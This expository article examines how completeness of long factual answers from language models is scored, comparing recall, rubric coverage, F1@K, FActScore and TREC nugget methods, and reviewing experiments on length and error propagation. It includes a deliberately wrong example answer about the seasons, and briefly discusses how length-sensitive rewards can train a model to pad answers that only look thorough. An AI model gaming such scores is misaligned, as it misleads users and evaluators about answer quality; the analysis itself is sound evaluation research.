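# Completeness as a Criterion for Factual Answers, and Whether Longer Answers Inflate It

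## What completeness means and why length can distort it

Completeness, one of the criteria evaluators use to score answers to factual questions, measures how much of the information an answer should contain is actually there. It matters most for long answers in free prose, which large language models (programs that learn to write from large bodies of text) now produce in great numbers. Most methods for checking such answers look only at whether their statements are true. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that far less work deals with what the answers leave out.

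Length complicates the scoring. A longer answer has more room for the required content, but also for mistakes and padding.

### One question, three answers

Take the question "What causes the seasons?" A short, correct answer might run:

> Earth spins on a tilted axis. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun gets more sunlight and has summer, while the other has winter.

A longer answer, also correct:

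> Earth spins on an axis tilted by 23.5 degrees, and the axis points the same way all year. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun gets more sunlight and has summer, while the other has winter. Distance from the Sun doesn't cause the seasons, since Earth is closest in January, at 91.4 million miles, and farthest in July, at 94.5 million.

And a flawed answer of exactly the same length:

> Earth spins on an axis tilted by 32.5 degrees, and the axis swings back and forth each year. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun gets more sunlight and has summer, while the other has winter. Distance makes northern summers hotter. Earth is closest to the Sun in July, at 91.4 million miles, and farthest in January, at 94.5 million.

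NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* explains the seasons by the tilt of Earth's axis and also mentions the popular belief that Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. The distances and their months come from NOAA's *Why Does Earth Have Seasons?* (2025). The angle and fixed direction of the axis come from an astronomy textbook on the City University of New York's website.

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked as true or false by itself. The short answer contains four claims: the axis is tilted, the hemisphere leaning toward the sun gets more light, that hemisphere has summer, and the other has winter. Each of the long answers contains ten. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Measuring completeness requires a standard, separate from the answer, for what it should have contained. Suppose a teacher wants five points: the tilt, the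 fixed direction of the axis, the extra sunlight, the opposite seasons in the two hemispheres, and the fact that distance is not the cause.

| Answer | Words | Claims | True claims | Factual precision | Teacher's points covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, correct | 24 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Long, correct | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Long, flawed | 60 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 3 of 5 |

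The flawed answer is two and a half times as long as the short one but no more complete. Its 36 extra words add five errors and none of the missing points. It still gets credit for mentioning the tilt, although it gives the wrong angle.

The two distances in miles are true in both long answers but irrelevant to a reader who wants to know why summer is warm. They still raise the flawed answer's precision. Without them, it would have three true claims out of eight, and its precision would drop from 50 to 38 per cent even though it contained no new errors.

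The teacher also chooses what goes on the list. A teacher of seven-year-olds might want only the three points in the short answer and give it full marks. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can definitively list the facts an answer must include. Instead, they filter irrelevant material out of a chosen collection of texts and measure completeness against what remains.

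### Three ways to score completeness

Whoever or whatever gives the score is the grader: a person, or a language model that receives the question, the answer and written instructions.

The quickest method is for a grader to read the answer and give it one overall rating. A prompt in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, asks a language model to rate completeness from 1 to 5. Its definition includes whether the answer "accurately captures the main points", so an error can lower the completeness rating of an answer that omits nothing. The scale in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a test of methods for evaluating factuality, combines even more kinds of fault. A 3 can mean an inaccuracy, an omission or an unsupported statement, and readers can't tell which from the number. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form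 Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare answers and found that the experts often disagreed because they valued different properties. They advised giving up the single overall score. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) write in *LongRecall* that a model grader that takes in everything at once tends to lose track of details as the texts grow longer.

Instead of relying on an impression, an evaluator can fix a list of reference facts and measure recall, the fraction of them that the answer states or implies. Ardestani and colleagues give an example with four European film directors on the list: Fellini, Godard, Bergman and Boleslawski. The answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and spells Boleslawski differently, but both count. Godard doesn't count because the answer mentions him only as an inspiration for somebody else, and Bergman doesn't because the answer refers to Ingmar's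 son. Recall is therefore two out of four. A program that matched surnames might have credited Godard and Bergman instead. Some methods use no list and set a target number of true claims, commonly based on what other models write. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call that brittle because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the asker wants.

Rubric coverage is the weighted share of a question's written criteria that an answer satisfies. A criterion can require more than a single fact. Chen and colleagues' GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions about things a person might see through smart glasses, with about 15 yes-or-no checks per question. A check can require at least two dishes from a list of seven, or steps in the right order. Checks on essential content carry 60 per cent of the weight, valuable additions 30 and background 10. A contradiction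 lowers the score more than an omission does, and naming a dish outside the list does not affect the score. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which applies OpenAI's medical benchmark, describes a rubric that tags each criterion as accuracy, completeness or one of three other qualities, so that an evaluator can read the completeness results separately.

GAMUT also shows that one system can give more complete answers than another and still make more errors. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted 2.6 per cent of the checks and missed 38.6 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted 5.9 per cent and missed 30.5 per cent. Even the top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed far more checks than it contradicted, at 29.2 against 4.1 per cent. That model also drafted the rubrics, which human annotators then revised, so its first place deserves some caution. Two other graders produced much the same ranking, but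 they used the same rubrics.

### Why omissions should cost something

An evaluator could avoid much of the trouble with length by scoring factual precision alone, but that score would not penalize a short, true answer that could hurt someone by leaving out important information.

Suppose a person with flu asks how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult may take in a day, and the answer is "up to 4,000 milligrams". That is true, so the answer's factual precision is 100 per cent, but it leaves out important information. The limit applies to all the medicines a person is taking, according to FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, a notice from the US drug regulator, and more than 600 medicines contain the drug. Someone who takes eight 500-milligram tablets as well as a flu remedy that contains it has followed the answer and exceeded the limit, and an overdose can cause severe liver damage.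 NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, the British health service's guidance, warns against this combination. It also says to leave at least four hours between doses and that people under 50 kilograms may need a lower dose. Adding six words to the answer, "counting every medicine that contains it", would have covered the main danger, so fixing an omission does not always require a long answer.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such gaps are in medical advice from AI models. It uses 100 cases modelled on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, with 4,249 possible actions that physicians rated for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe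 harm in 37 per cent of cases, a risk that a measure counting only false statements would miss. The omission figures are probably somewhat high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many of the gaps concerned counselling and follow-up. Even so, readers cannot easily notice a gap because, as Wu and colleagues observe, a trusted but incomplete answer looks just like a comprehensive one.

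Graders can miss gaps too, sometimes because they are instructed to ignore them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt from a working system that checked AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. The prompt told the grader that information missing from the note was not an error and must not be flagged. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) used 60 medical scenarios and scored harm from what models said separately from harm from what they left out. One model grader, following a detailed protocol, found some harm from omission in 551 answers. A second, using a simpler rubric, found none in 477 of them. Two physicians who applied the simpler rubric agreed with the second grader about as well as with each other, or better, so Gringras attributes the missed harm to the rubric. He designed the scenarios so that caution conflicted with helpfulness, and the proportion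 would likely differ on ordinary questions.

### How a longer answer gains score

Once omissions cost something, adding material becomes a way to score higher, and the added material can be of very different worth.

The extra material in a longer answer may be true and relevant. The long correct answer about the seasons covers all five of the teacher's points, including two that the short one leaves out. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case in which an expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head. The expert preferred the one that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause over the one that offered a single theory, and noted that both had left out genetics.

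The extra material in a longer answer may be true but unnecessary, like the distances in miles. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) sorts the claims in model answers by importance. On questions with a single answer, the average response contained about four vital claims, eight moderately important ones and ten less important ones. Scoring against a fixed list of claims gives no credit for unnecessary ones unless they are on the list. Scoring against a target number of true claims does give credit for them, and an overall rating may.

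A long answer may also only look thorough. The two long answers about the seasons have the same layout and number of claims and seem about equally exact, so a grader who does not check the astronomy has little reason to prefer either. The same work on importance includes a similar test, in which a language model rewrote responses to open-ended questions so that the most important piece of information was wrong. The average number of claims hardly changed, from 29.04 to 29.09, so a grader could not have detected the errors by counting claims.

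Comparisons between models suggest that making more claims can add little coverage. On one of the question sets that Jafari and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4 per cent of the facts, while GPT-4o mini made about five and covered 42.6 per cent. Gemini's precision was 28.6 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini. A claim without support in the retrieved evidence may still be true, and the two models differ in more than length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

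A count of words or claims also doesn't show whether an answer adds detail by making more claims or by making its claims more specific. "Tilted by 23.5 degrees" is only three words longer than "tilted" but more informative. Dejl and colleagues count a specific claim as covering the general claim it implies. Specific claims are also easier to get wrong. An answer that said "tilted by 32.5 degrees" would be false, even though "tilted" alone would have been true. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) treats leaving out a subject as a different fault from mentioning it without specifics, such as the particular data that a company collects. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), on systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, has a separate category for answers that give the high-level idea but lack the procedure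 or the parameters. Adding a missing number may improve such an answer more than adding another paragraph.

All this matters more when the scores go into training. A reward model learns to score new answers from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, each receives a score as its reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the score doesn't record why an answer did well, the model can learn to write long answers that inform or long answers that merely look thorough, depending on which kind was rewarded. Leaving omissions out of the reward also has a drawback. Gringras argues that training improves whatever evaluators grade while the ungraded faults accumulate, though his study compared finished models and could not test the effect of training directly.

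Suppose a grader gives the short answer about the seasons 3 out of 5 and both of the long ones 5. Only the correct long answer earns the higher score by adding information the short one lacked. When a completeness score rises with length, the score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the rise comes from added correct information.

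## How scoring formulas respond to an added claim

Suppose a model has drafted an answer and could add one more claim, which has probability p of being true. Whether the addition raises the expected score depends on the formula, and most formulas have a break-even value of p. Below, T is the number of claims in the draft and S is the number that evidence supports, so the draft's factual precision is S/T. The flawed answer about the seasons had T = 10 and S = 5.

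### Recall and factual precision

Adding a claim to an answer never lowers its recall against a fixed list of facts, because the answer still covers every fact it covered before. If the claim has any chance of supplying a missing fact, expected recall rises. A false or irrelevant claim leaves recall unchanged.

An added claim can lower an answer's factual precision. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures precision by checking every claim in an answer against a source such as Wikipedia. It weights all claims equally and excludes answers in which the model declines to respond. Human annotators applied the measure to biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5.

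If an answer has S true claims out of T, adding a claim with probability p of being true changes its expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). Precision is expected to rise when p > S/T, meaning the new claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. A claim with a 65 per cent chance of being true would raise the expected precision of a biography at ChatGPT's average and lower that of one at PerplexityAI's. A writer who wanted only to maximise expected precision would state just the one claim they were surest of. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by abstaining often or by giving fewer facts, and they leave recall for later work.

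The human ratings discourage padding, because statements that annotators marked as irrelevant count against the score. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. Excluding those statements would have raised its score to about 85 per cent.

### Rubric coverage

Rubric coverage is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. Most criteria require an answer to include something. An added claim can raise the score by satisfying one of these, and can lower it only by breaking a criterion that prohibits content. Suppose a claim has probability q of satisfying an unmet criterion of weight w, and probability r of breaking a prohibition of weight v. The claim raises expected coverage when qw > rv. If no prohibition applies, any q above zero raises expected coverage, however likely the claim is to be false.

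None of the teacher's five points about the seasons prohibits a claim, so the short answer and the flawed one both get 3 out of 5. If the teacher adds a sixth criterion of equal weight, that the answer must not say distance makes summers hotter, the short answer gets 4 out of 6 and the flawed one gets 3 out of 6. The wrong angle of tilt still doesn't lower the score, because the teacher didn't think to include a criterion against it.

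*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in RubricHub, a collection widely used for training, 90.2 per cent of the criteria require something to be present and only 8.6 per cent require something to be absent. The paper's own training reward therefore combines coverage with a measure of precision.

### F1@K, a score with a target number of claims

Wei and colleagues (2024) combined precision with a form of recall that needs no list. They set a target number of true claims, K, and computed recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of true claims in the answer. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so a low value of either lowers the score sharply.

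*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adopts F1@K but counts only claims that somebody could plausibly verify, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. A language model extracts the claims, each claim is sent to Google as a search query, and a second model judges whether the results support it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary measure, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

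While S is below K, putting S/T and S/K into the formula gives

> F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Adding one claim changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(T + 1 + K). The expected score rises when p > S/(T + K), which is half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed one half. Any claim that is more likely true than false therefore raises the expected score of an answer still short of its target, even if every claim so far has been correct.

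Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and the score becomes 2P/(P + 1), which depends only on precision. The break-even point jumps to S/T, the same as for precision alone.

An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 and a target of 64 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.47, so it scores 60/104, or 0.577. Another claim raises the expected score if p, its probability of being supported, exceeds 0.288. If the answer gains 20 claims, of which only 8 are supported, recall rises to 0.59 and the score to 76/124, or 0.613, even though precision falls to 0.63 and the number of unsupported claims rises from 10 to 22.

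### How the choice of K changes the result

The same 20 claims can raise or lower the score, depending on the target.

| Target K | Score before | Break-even p for the next claim | Score after adding 20 claims, 8 of them true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 or less | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| 32 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.776 |
| 40 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.760 |
| 64 | 0.577 | 0.288 | 0.613 |
| 128 | 0.357 | 0.179 | 0.404 |

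Adding the 20 claims lowers the score if the target is 37 or less and raises it if the target is 38 or more. Song and colleagues used targets from 11, for everyday conversations with ChatGPT, to 32, for a set of questions about objects and concepts. The added claims would have lowered the score under all of their targets.

Song and colleagues set K for each set of questions to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. *Only Say What You Know* describes it as the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower and makes the score stricter about errors. Either way, if most of those models became wordier, K would rise, and a model whose answers had not changed would lose recall and face a lower break-even point. Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favours longer outputs and penalises short, direct answers when other models add auxiliary information.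 For example, a version of GPT-3.5 that averaged about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0, while a later one that averaged fewer than 9 scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the later version's weak result to low recall.

A single target also applies to every question in a set, however many facts each one needs. Suppose K is 21 but a question needs only eight facts. An answer that gives only those eight, all correct, scores 16/29, or 0.55. Adding 13 true claims that the question doesn't need raises the score to 1. VeriScore filters out unverifiable claims but doesn't test for relevance. Wei and colleagues' checker does, but Song and colleagues criticize its relevance test for also discarding claims worth checking.

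The target K is easier to defend when the task sets it. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives a model a list of claims to include and sets K to the length of the list. For open questions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants, but an evaluator still has to guess that number.

### A fixed penalty for each false claim

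An evaluator could instead award one point for each true claim and deduct a fixed penalty, λ, for each false one. A new claim with probability p of being true then adds p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is one half when the penalty is one point and three quarters when it is three points. It does not depend on the rest of the answer or on the length of other models' answers.

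With a penalty of one point, the 20 extra claims lower the score of the answer in the worked example from 30 − 10 = 20 points to 38 − 22 = 16.

F1@K also implicitly penalizes false claims. Its break-even point of 0.288 at K = 64 corresponds to a penalty of λ = 0.4, so one true claim makes up for almost two and a half false ones. At K = 128, one true claim makes up for more than four and a half.

A fixed penalty doesn't prevent padding, because each true but irrelevant claim adds a full point and the total has no cap. Preventing padding requires a relevance test or a length penalty, such as the per-character deductions in some current benchmarks.

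### An early charge for length

In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, penalized longer answers to definition questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Systems answered these questions with passages from news articles.

The method came from a pilot study by Voorhees, described in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Assessors listed the facts, or nuggets, that a response might contain and marked as vital those that a good definition must include. Counting every piece of information in a response proved unworkable, so Voorhees couldn't compute precision in the usual way. With recall alone, a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection, so Voorhees used length as a rough substitute for precision.

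Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, set out the official formula:

> recall R = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list
>
> allowance = 100 characters × all nuggets found, vital or not
>
> precision P = 1 if the response fits within the allowance, otherwise allowance / length
>
> score = 26PR / (25P + R)

An optional nugget doesn't raise recall, but it adds 100 characters to the length allowance. A false statement can lower the score only through its length. The 25 and 26 in the formula come from a general version of the harmonic mean, in which a parameter, β, sets the importance of recall relative to precision. TREC used β = 5. Voorhees calls the value arbitrary, though she notes that assessors cared most about content and that length was only a crude measure of precision.

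One of her examples is a response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" that contained two of three vital nuggets and one optional one, which gave it a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. At exactly 300 characters, it would have scored 0.675. Adding a 100-character passage that contained nothing on the list would have lowered the score to 0.670, while adding one that contained the missing vital nugget would have raised it to 1. Adding a passage would therefore have raised the expected score if the passage had more than about a 2 per cent chance of containing that nugget. If recall and precision had been weighted equally, the chance would have had to be more than about 32 per cent.

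Systems could therefore return a great deal of text with little penalty. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a baseline that collected whole sentences mentioning the subject. It skipped a sentence if more than 70 per cent of its words had already appeared and stopped at about 4,000 characters, a limit they set high because the formula favoured recall. The baseline scored 0.49 and beat every entry except BBN's own three, the best of which scored 0.555. The median was 0.192. The system from Hildebrandt and colleagues scored 0.309 with responses averaging 620 characters, while the winner's averaged 2,059.

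The BBN team offered two explanations, that the field was immature or that the long answers had "fooled" the score. Their error analysis at least partly fits the second. Perfect precision would have raised their best result only from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

Long responses did well partly for reasons other than the formula. In the pilot, assessors first rated the responses for content and organization without counting anything. They gave the highest ratings to systems F and A, whose responses averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, and the lowest to C and H, whose responses averaged 85 and 34. The very short responses had probably left out things the assessors wanted. But system B, which wrote the longest responses at 1,237 characters, finished in the lower half on both assessors' scores.

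The vital label also has problems. Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that a response with every optional nugget and no vital one scores zero. For the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, the assessors marked the number of employees as vital and the location of its headquarters as optional, and Hildebrandt and colleagues saw no good reason for the difference.

The nugget method is still in use. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, in which language models take over listing nuggets, labelling them and finding them in responses. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports on its use at TREC. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* describes the resulting scores as versions of recall, some of which give weight to optional nuggets or partial matches. On their own, these scores do not penalize length.

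### Errors in matching claims to the list

Recall also depends on whether the evaluator correctly recognizes which facts an answer contains. Let c be the share of the list that the answer really covers, h the share of those facts that the evaluator recognizes, and f the share of missing facts that the evaluator credits by mistake. Then

> measured recall = ch + (1 − c)f

A longer answer can raise f without raising c, because each extra claim is another chance for a false match. If each irrelevant claim had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being mistaken for a particular missing fact, 20 such claims would have a 10 per cent chance of producing a false match for that fact, and 60 would have a 26 per cent chance.

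LongRecall, the method of Ardestani and colleagues, limits this by checking only the claims that most resemble each reference fact. It first selects claims with similar wording and uses a language model to check whether any of them, alone or together, entail the fact. If not, it repeats the check with claims that have similar meaning.

Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with giving a model both complete lists in a single prompt. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, the single prompt found 92 per cent of the real matches, but only 36 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. Together, these figures imply about 2.6 reported matches for every real one. In some of them, the model had matched a reference fact to itself rather than to anything in the answer. LongRecall reported 1.2 matches for every real one with the same model, and almost exactly one with a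 stricter model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

Recall can also come out too low. On ExpertQA, where experts' answers are in ordinary prose, LongRecall with Qwen reported only about 0.6 matches for every real one. These ratios cover pairs of facts that at least one method had matched. Another language model judged which pairs really matched, though it agreed well with the researchers' own judgements on a sample.

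Stating the same information in more words can lower measured recall, even though in theory recall can't fall when an answer grows. On QAMPARI, LongRecall missed some matches because a wordy claim no longer looked similar enough to a short reference fact.

### Specific claims and vague ones

When LongRecall used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the more lenient model, many of its false matches came from accepting a general statement where the reference gave a specific year or technical detail. These errors favour vague answers, which already have an advantage in factual precision.

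Vague claims have an advantage over specific ones because two statements can't both be true more often than either one is (the conjunction rule of probability). Suppose a model assigns a 99 per cent probability to Earth's axis being tilted and, if it is, an 80 per cent probability to the angle being 23.5 degrees. The specific claim then has about a 79 per cent chance of being true. Replacing "tilted" with "tilted by 23.5 degrees" makes the answer more informative, but it lowers the expected number of true claims without changing the total, so expected precision and expected F1@K both fall.

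How much an error lowers the score depends on how the evaluator divides sentences into claims. If a model writes "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" with only the year wrong, FActScore's method could divide the sentence into three facts, two of them correct. VeriScore keeps the place and date with the event and requires support for every part, so the whole claim fails.

Yaniv and Foster (1995) described the same tension in human estimates as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wide range is more likely to contain the true figure but gives the listener less information. People in their experiments often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true figure to a very wide one that included it.

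A scoring formula can reflect that preference by giving more points for detail. If a true vague claim earns one point and a true specific one earns 1 + b, the model in the tilt example scores higher on average by giving the angle when 0.79(1 + b) > 0.99, which means b must be more than about a quarter of a point. A reference list that names the angle has a similar effect, as long as the evaluator doesn't accept "tilted" as a match.

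### What determines p in practice

In these formulas p is the chance that a claim is true, but an evaluator records whether a checker found support for it. Annotators working with Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with Google results and found support for 55 per cent, a contradiction for 2.8 per cent and inconclusive evidence for the rest. VeriScore treats contradicted and inconclusive claims alike, so a true but obscure claim can lower an answer's score as much as a false one.

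Arithmetic also can't predict what a model will add when asked for more, or whether a grader will judge the additions by their content or their number. Both questions require experiments. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less often correct, which suggests that p falls as an answer grows, though it may stay high. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's biographies had a factual precision of 94.5 per cent at 100 words and 90.5 per cent at 500. If the longer biographies contained the shorter ones and spread their claims evenly, the extra 400 words were about 89.5 per cent accurate. That is low enough to reduce precision, but far above F1@K's break-even point, which is at most one half for an answer that hasn't reached its target.

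## Experiments that ask a model for longer answers

The GPT-4o biographies come from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues varied only the requested length. They gave an August 2024 version of the model the request "Tell me a bio of" and a name, and asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The 183 names were those from FActScore, some famous and some obscure. A second set of requests covered 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from fields including music and chemistry. The model always produced its most probable next word, so random variation had little effect.

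The biographies' factual precision fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 per cent at 100 words to 96.9 at 500.

### Checking the claims

Those drops are small enough that the checking method matters. Zhao and colleagues built their own, called BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). A language model splits the answer into claims, and a second model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, a third model rewrites the claim to make sense by itself and writes one Google query. BAFE then compares the claim with the titles and snippets of the top five results. A claim counts as an error if neither the page nor the search results support it.

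The second round was added because FActScore relies on a single page. For example, the Wikipedia article on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejects a true claim about the director that the film's article would confirm.

Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from 18 biographies written by three models. They were unanimous on 685 claims, or 87 per cent. BAFE matched the majority verdict on 89.31 per cent of the claims. SAFE, Wei and colleagues' search-based checker, matched it on 84.48 per cent, and FActScore on 69.97 per cent.

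BAFE's verdicts therefore differ from people's on about one claim in nine, while the effect it is measuring is four points at most. If its errors were equally common at every length, the direction of the trend would be the same. But BAFE may reject true claims more often in long biographies, because the details a model adds late tend to be obscure and a search snippet is less likely to confirm them. Part of the measured drop would then come from BAFE's errors. The 89.31 per cent agreement rate is an average over all the claims, so it can't rule this out.

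The choice of evidence used to check claims can affect precision much more than length did. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproducibility study, rechecked claims from biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision dropped by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and their ranking changed.

### How much truth the extra words added

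A falling percentage can hide a growing amount of true content. Suppose a 100-word biography makes 20 claims and the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words. Zhao and colleagues' percentages then give these totals:

| | 100 words | 500 words | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 20 | 100 | 5 times |
| True claims | 18.9 | 90.5 | 4.8 times |
| False claims | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.6 times |

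The extra 400 words contain 71.6 true claims and 8.4 false ones, so 89.5 per cent of the added claims are correct. By the same calculation, the longer answers on the 140 other subjects contain 4.9 times as many true claims and 8.2 times as many false ones, and 96.6 per cent of the added claims are correct. In both cases, the number of false claims grew by a larger factor than the number of true ones.

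Under a fixed penalty for errors, the longer biography would score higher unless the penalty for one false claim exceeded the credit for about 8.5 true ones. A penalty that large could be reasonable, because someone who copies facts from the long biography risks repeating nine or ten errors, compared with about one from the short biography, and has no way of telling which claims are false.

On the same assumptions, the 200-word figure implies that the second hundred words are about 89.9 per cent correct and the next three hundred about 89.4. Most of the fall in quality therefore comes right after the first hundred words. After that, average precision keeps falling mainly because the more accurate opening makes up a smaller share of the answer. A separate sentence-by-sentence count by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern, with precision of 97.08 per cent in the first sentence of a biography,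 92.01 in the second and 90.79 across all sentences after the first.

The calculation treats a long biography as a short one with more text added, which isn't quite how GPT-4o wrote them. In its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010 to October 2011. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he took the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues count as an error. Asking for more words changed a claim the model had already made, so the 89.5 per cent is a net figure.

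### Do early errors cause later ones?

One possible reason for the decline is error propagation, where a model makes a mistake and then builds on it. A longer answer leaves more room for this. To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues coded each supported claim in an answer as 0 and each unsupported claim as 1. They then measured the autocorrelation of the resulting series, which is the correlation between each value and the value a given number of places later. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.18 for neighbouring claims.

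A correlation of 0.1 is small but not quite negligible. If 9.5 per cent of claims are false, it implies that the chance of an error is about 19 per cent straight after another error and about 9 per cent after a true claim. Some of that difference probably comes from the way BAFE divides text, since a sentence about an invented film can yield several false claims in a row without any of them causing the next. Whatever its cause, a correlation that disappears two claims later can't account for a decline over hundreds of words.

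Zhao and colleagues also planted errors by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography. They then had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the altered version. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision fell by 14 points in the first sentence, as they intended, but by only half a point in the second. Across the later sentences, precision was 91.17 per cent after the false opening and 90.79 per cent after the true one.

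This is an easy test, because little in an actor's career depends on the year of his birth. An answer that names the wrong person and then describes that person's work would be a harder case. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected answers of that kind in *From Architecture to Output*. They asked three models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and followed it with at least one claim that built on it. Then they cut each answer off at the error, inserted the correct fact and let the model continue.

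When Sadi and colleagues inserted the correct fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, which weakens the evidence for propagation. On the 97 questions where the model continued in both cases, 60.8 per cent of the continuations had no errors after the new wrong fact and 54.6 per cent had none after the correct one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The continuations were about as long as in the original answers, with a median of 28 words after the correct fact and 29 both in the original answers and after the new wrong fact.

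When Sadi and colleagues asked the same questions again without showing the models any earlier answer, the models got 2 of the 111 right, so the first mistake wasn't keeping them from something they knew. They leave two explanations open. Any replacement may break the chain of elaboration that the original error supported, or the later errors may have been separate inventions that a new continuation happened to produce less often. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because they had kept only answers that built on a mistake, so almost any new continuation was likely to look better. Nearly two thirds of the answers also came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B. An early mistake could matter more on questions whose answers a model does know.

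Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) present evidence on the other side in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They combined five factual questions about a topic into one request and gave 600 such requests to 16 models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The models got the next answer right 57 per cent of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24 per cent of the time after three wrong answers. The researchers took this as confirmation that errors snowball.

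The same pattern could arise without snowballing. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct answers suggests an easy topic. Suppose models answered 60 per cent of questions correctly on the popular topics and 20 per cent on the obscure ones, with no answer affecting another. They would be right 60 per cent of the time after four correct answers and 24 per cent of the time after three wrong ones, which is almost exactly what Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found. The autocorrelation test largely avoids this problem because it compares each claim with the average for its own answer. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which examined whether sentences stayed true to a source text, also found only weak dependence between one sentence and the next.

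### Does the text already written get in the way?

A model generates each word from all the text before it, so accuracy might be harder to maintain after a longer text, even one with no mistakes. To isolate this effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words.

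The length of the first section made almost no difference to precision on the career section that followed. As an early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision on the career section fell from 92.50 to 92.26 per cent. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly, from 92.49 to 92.79 per cent.

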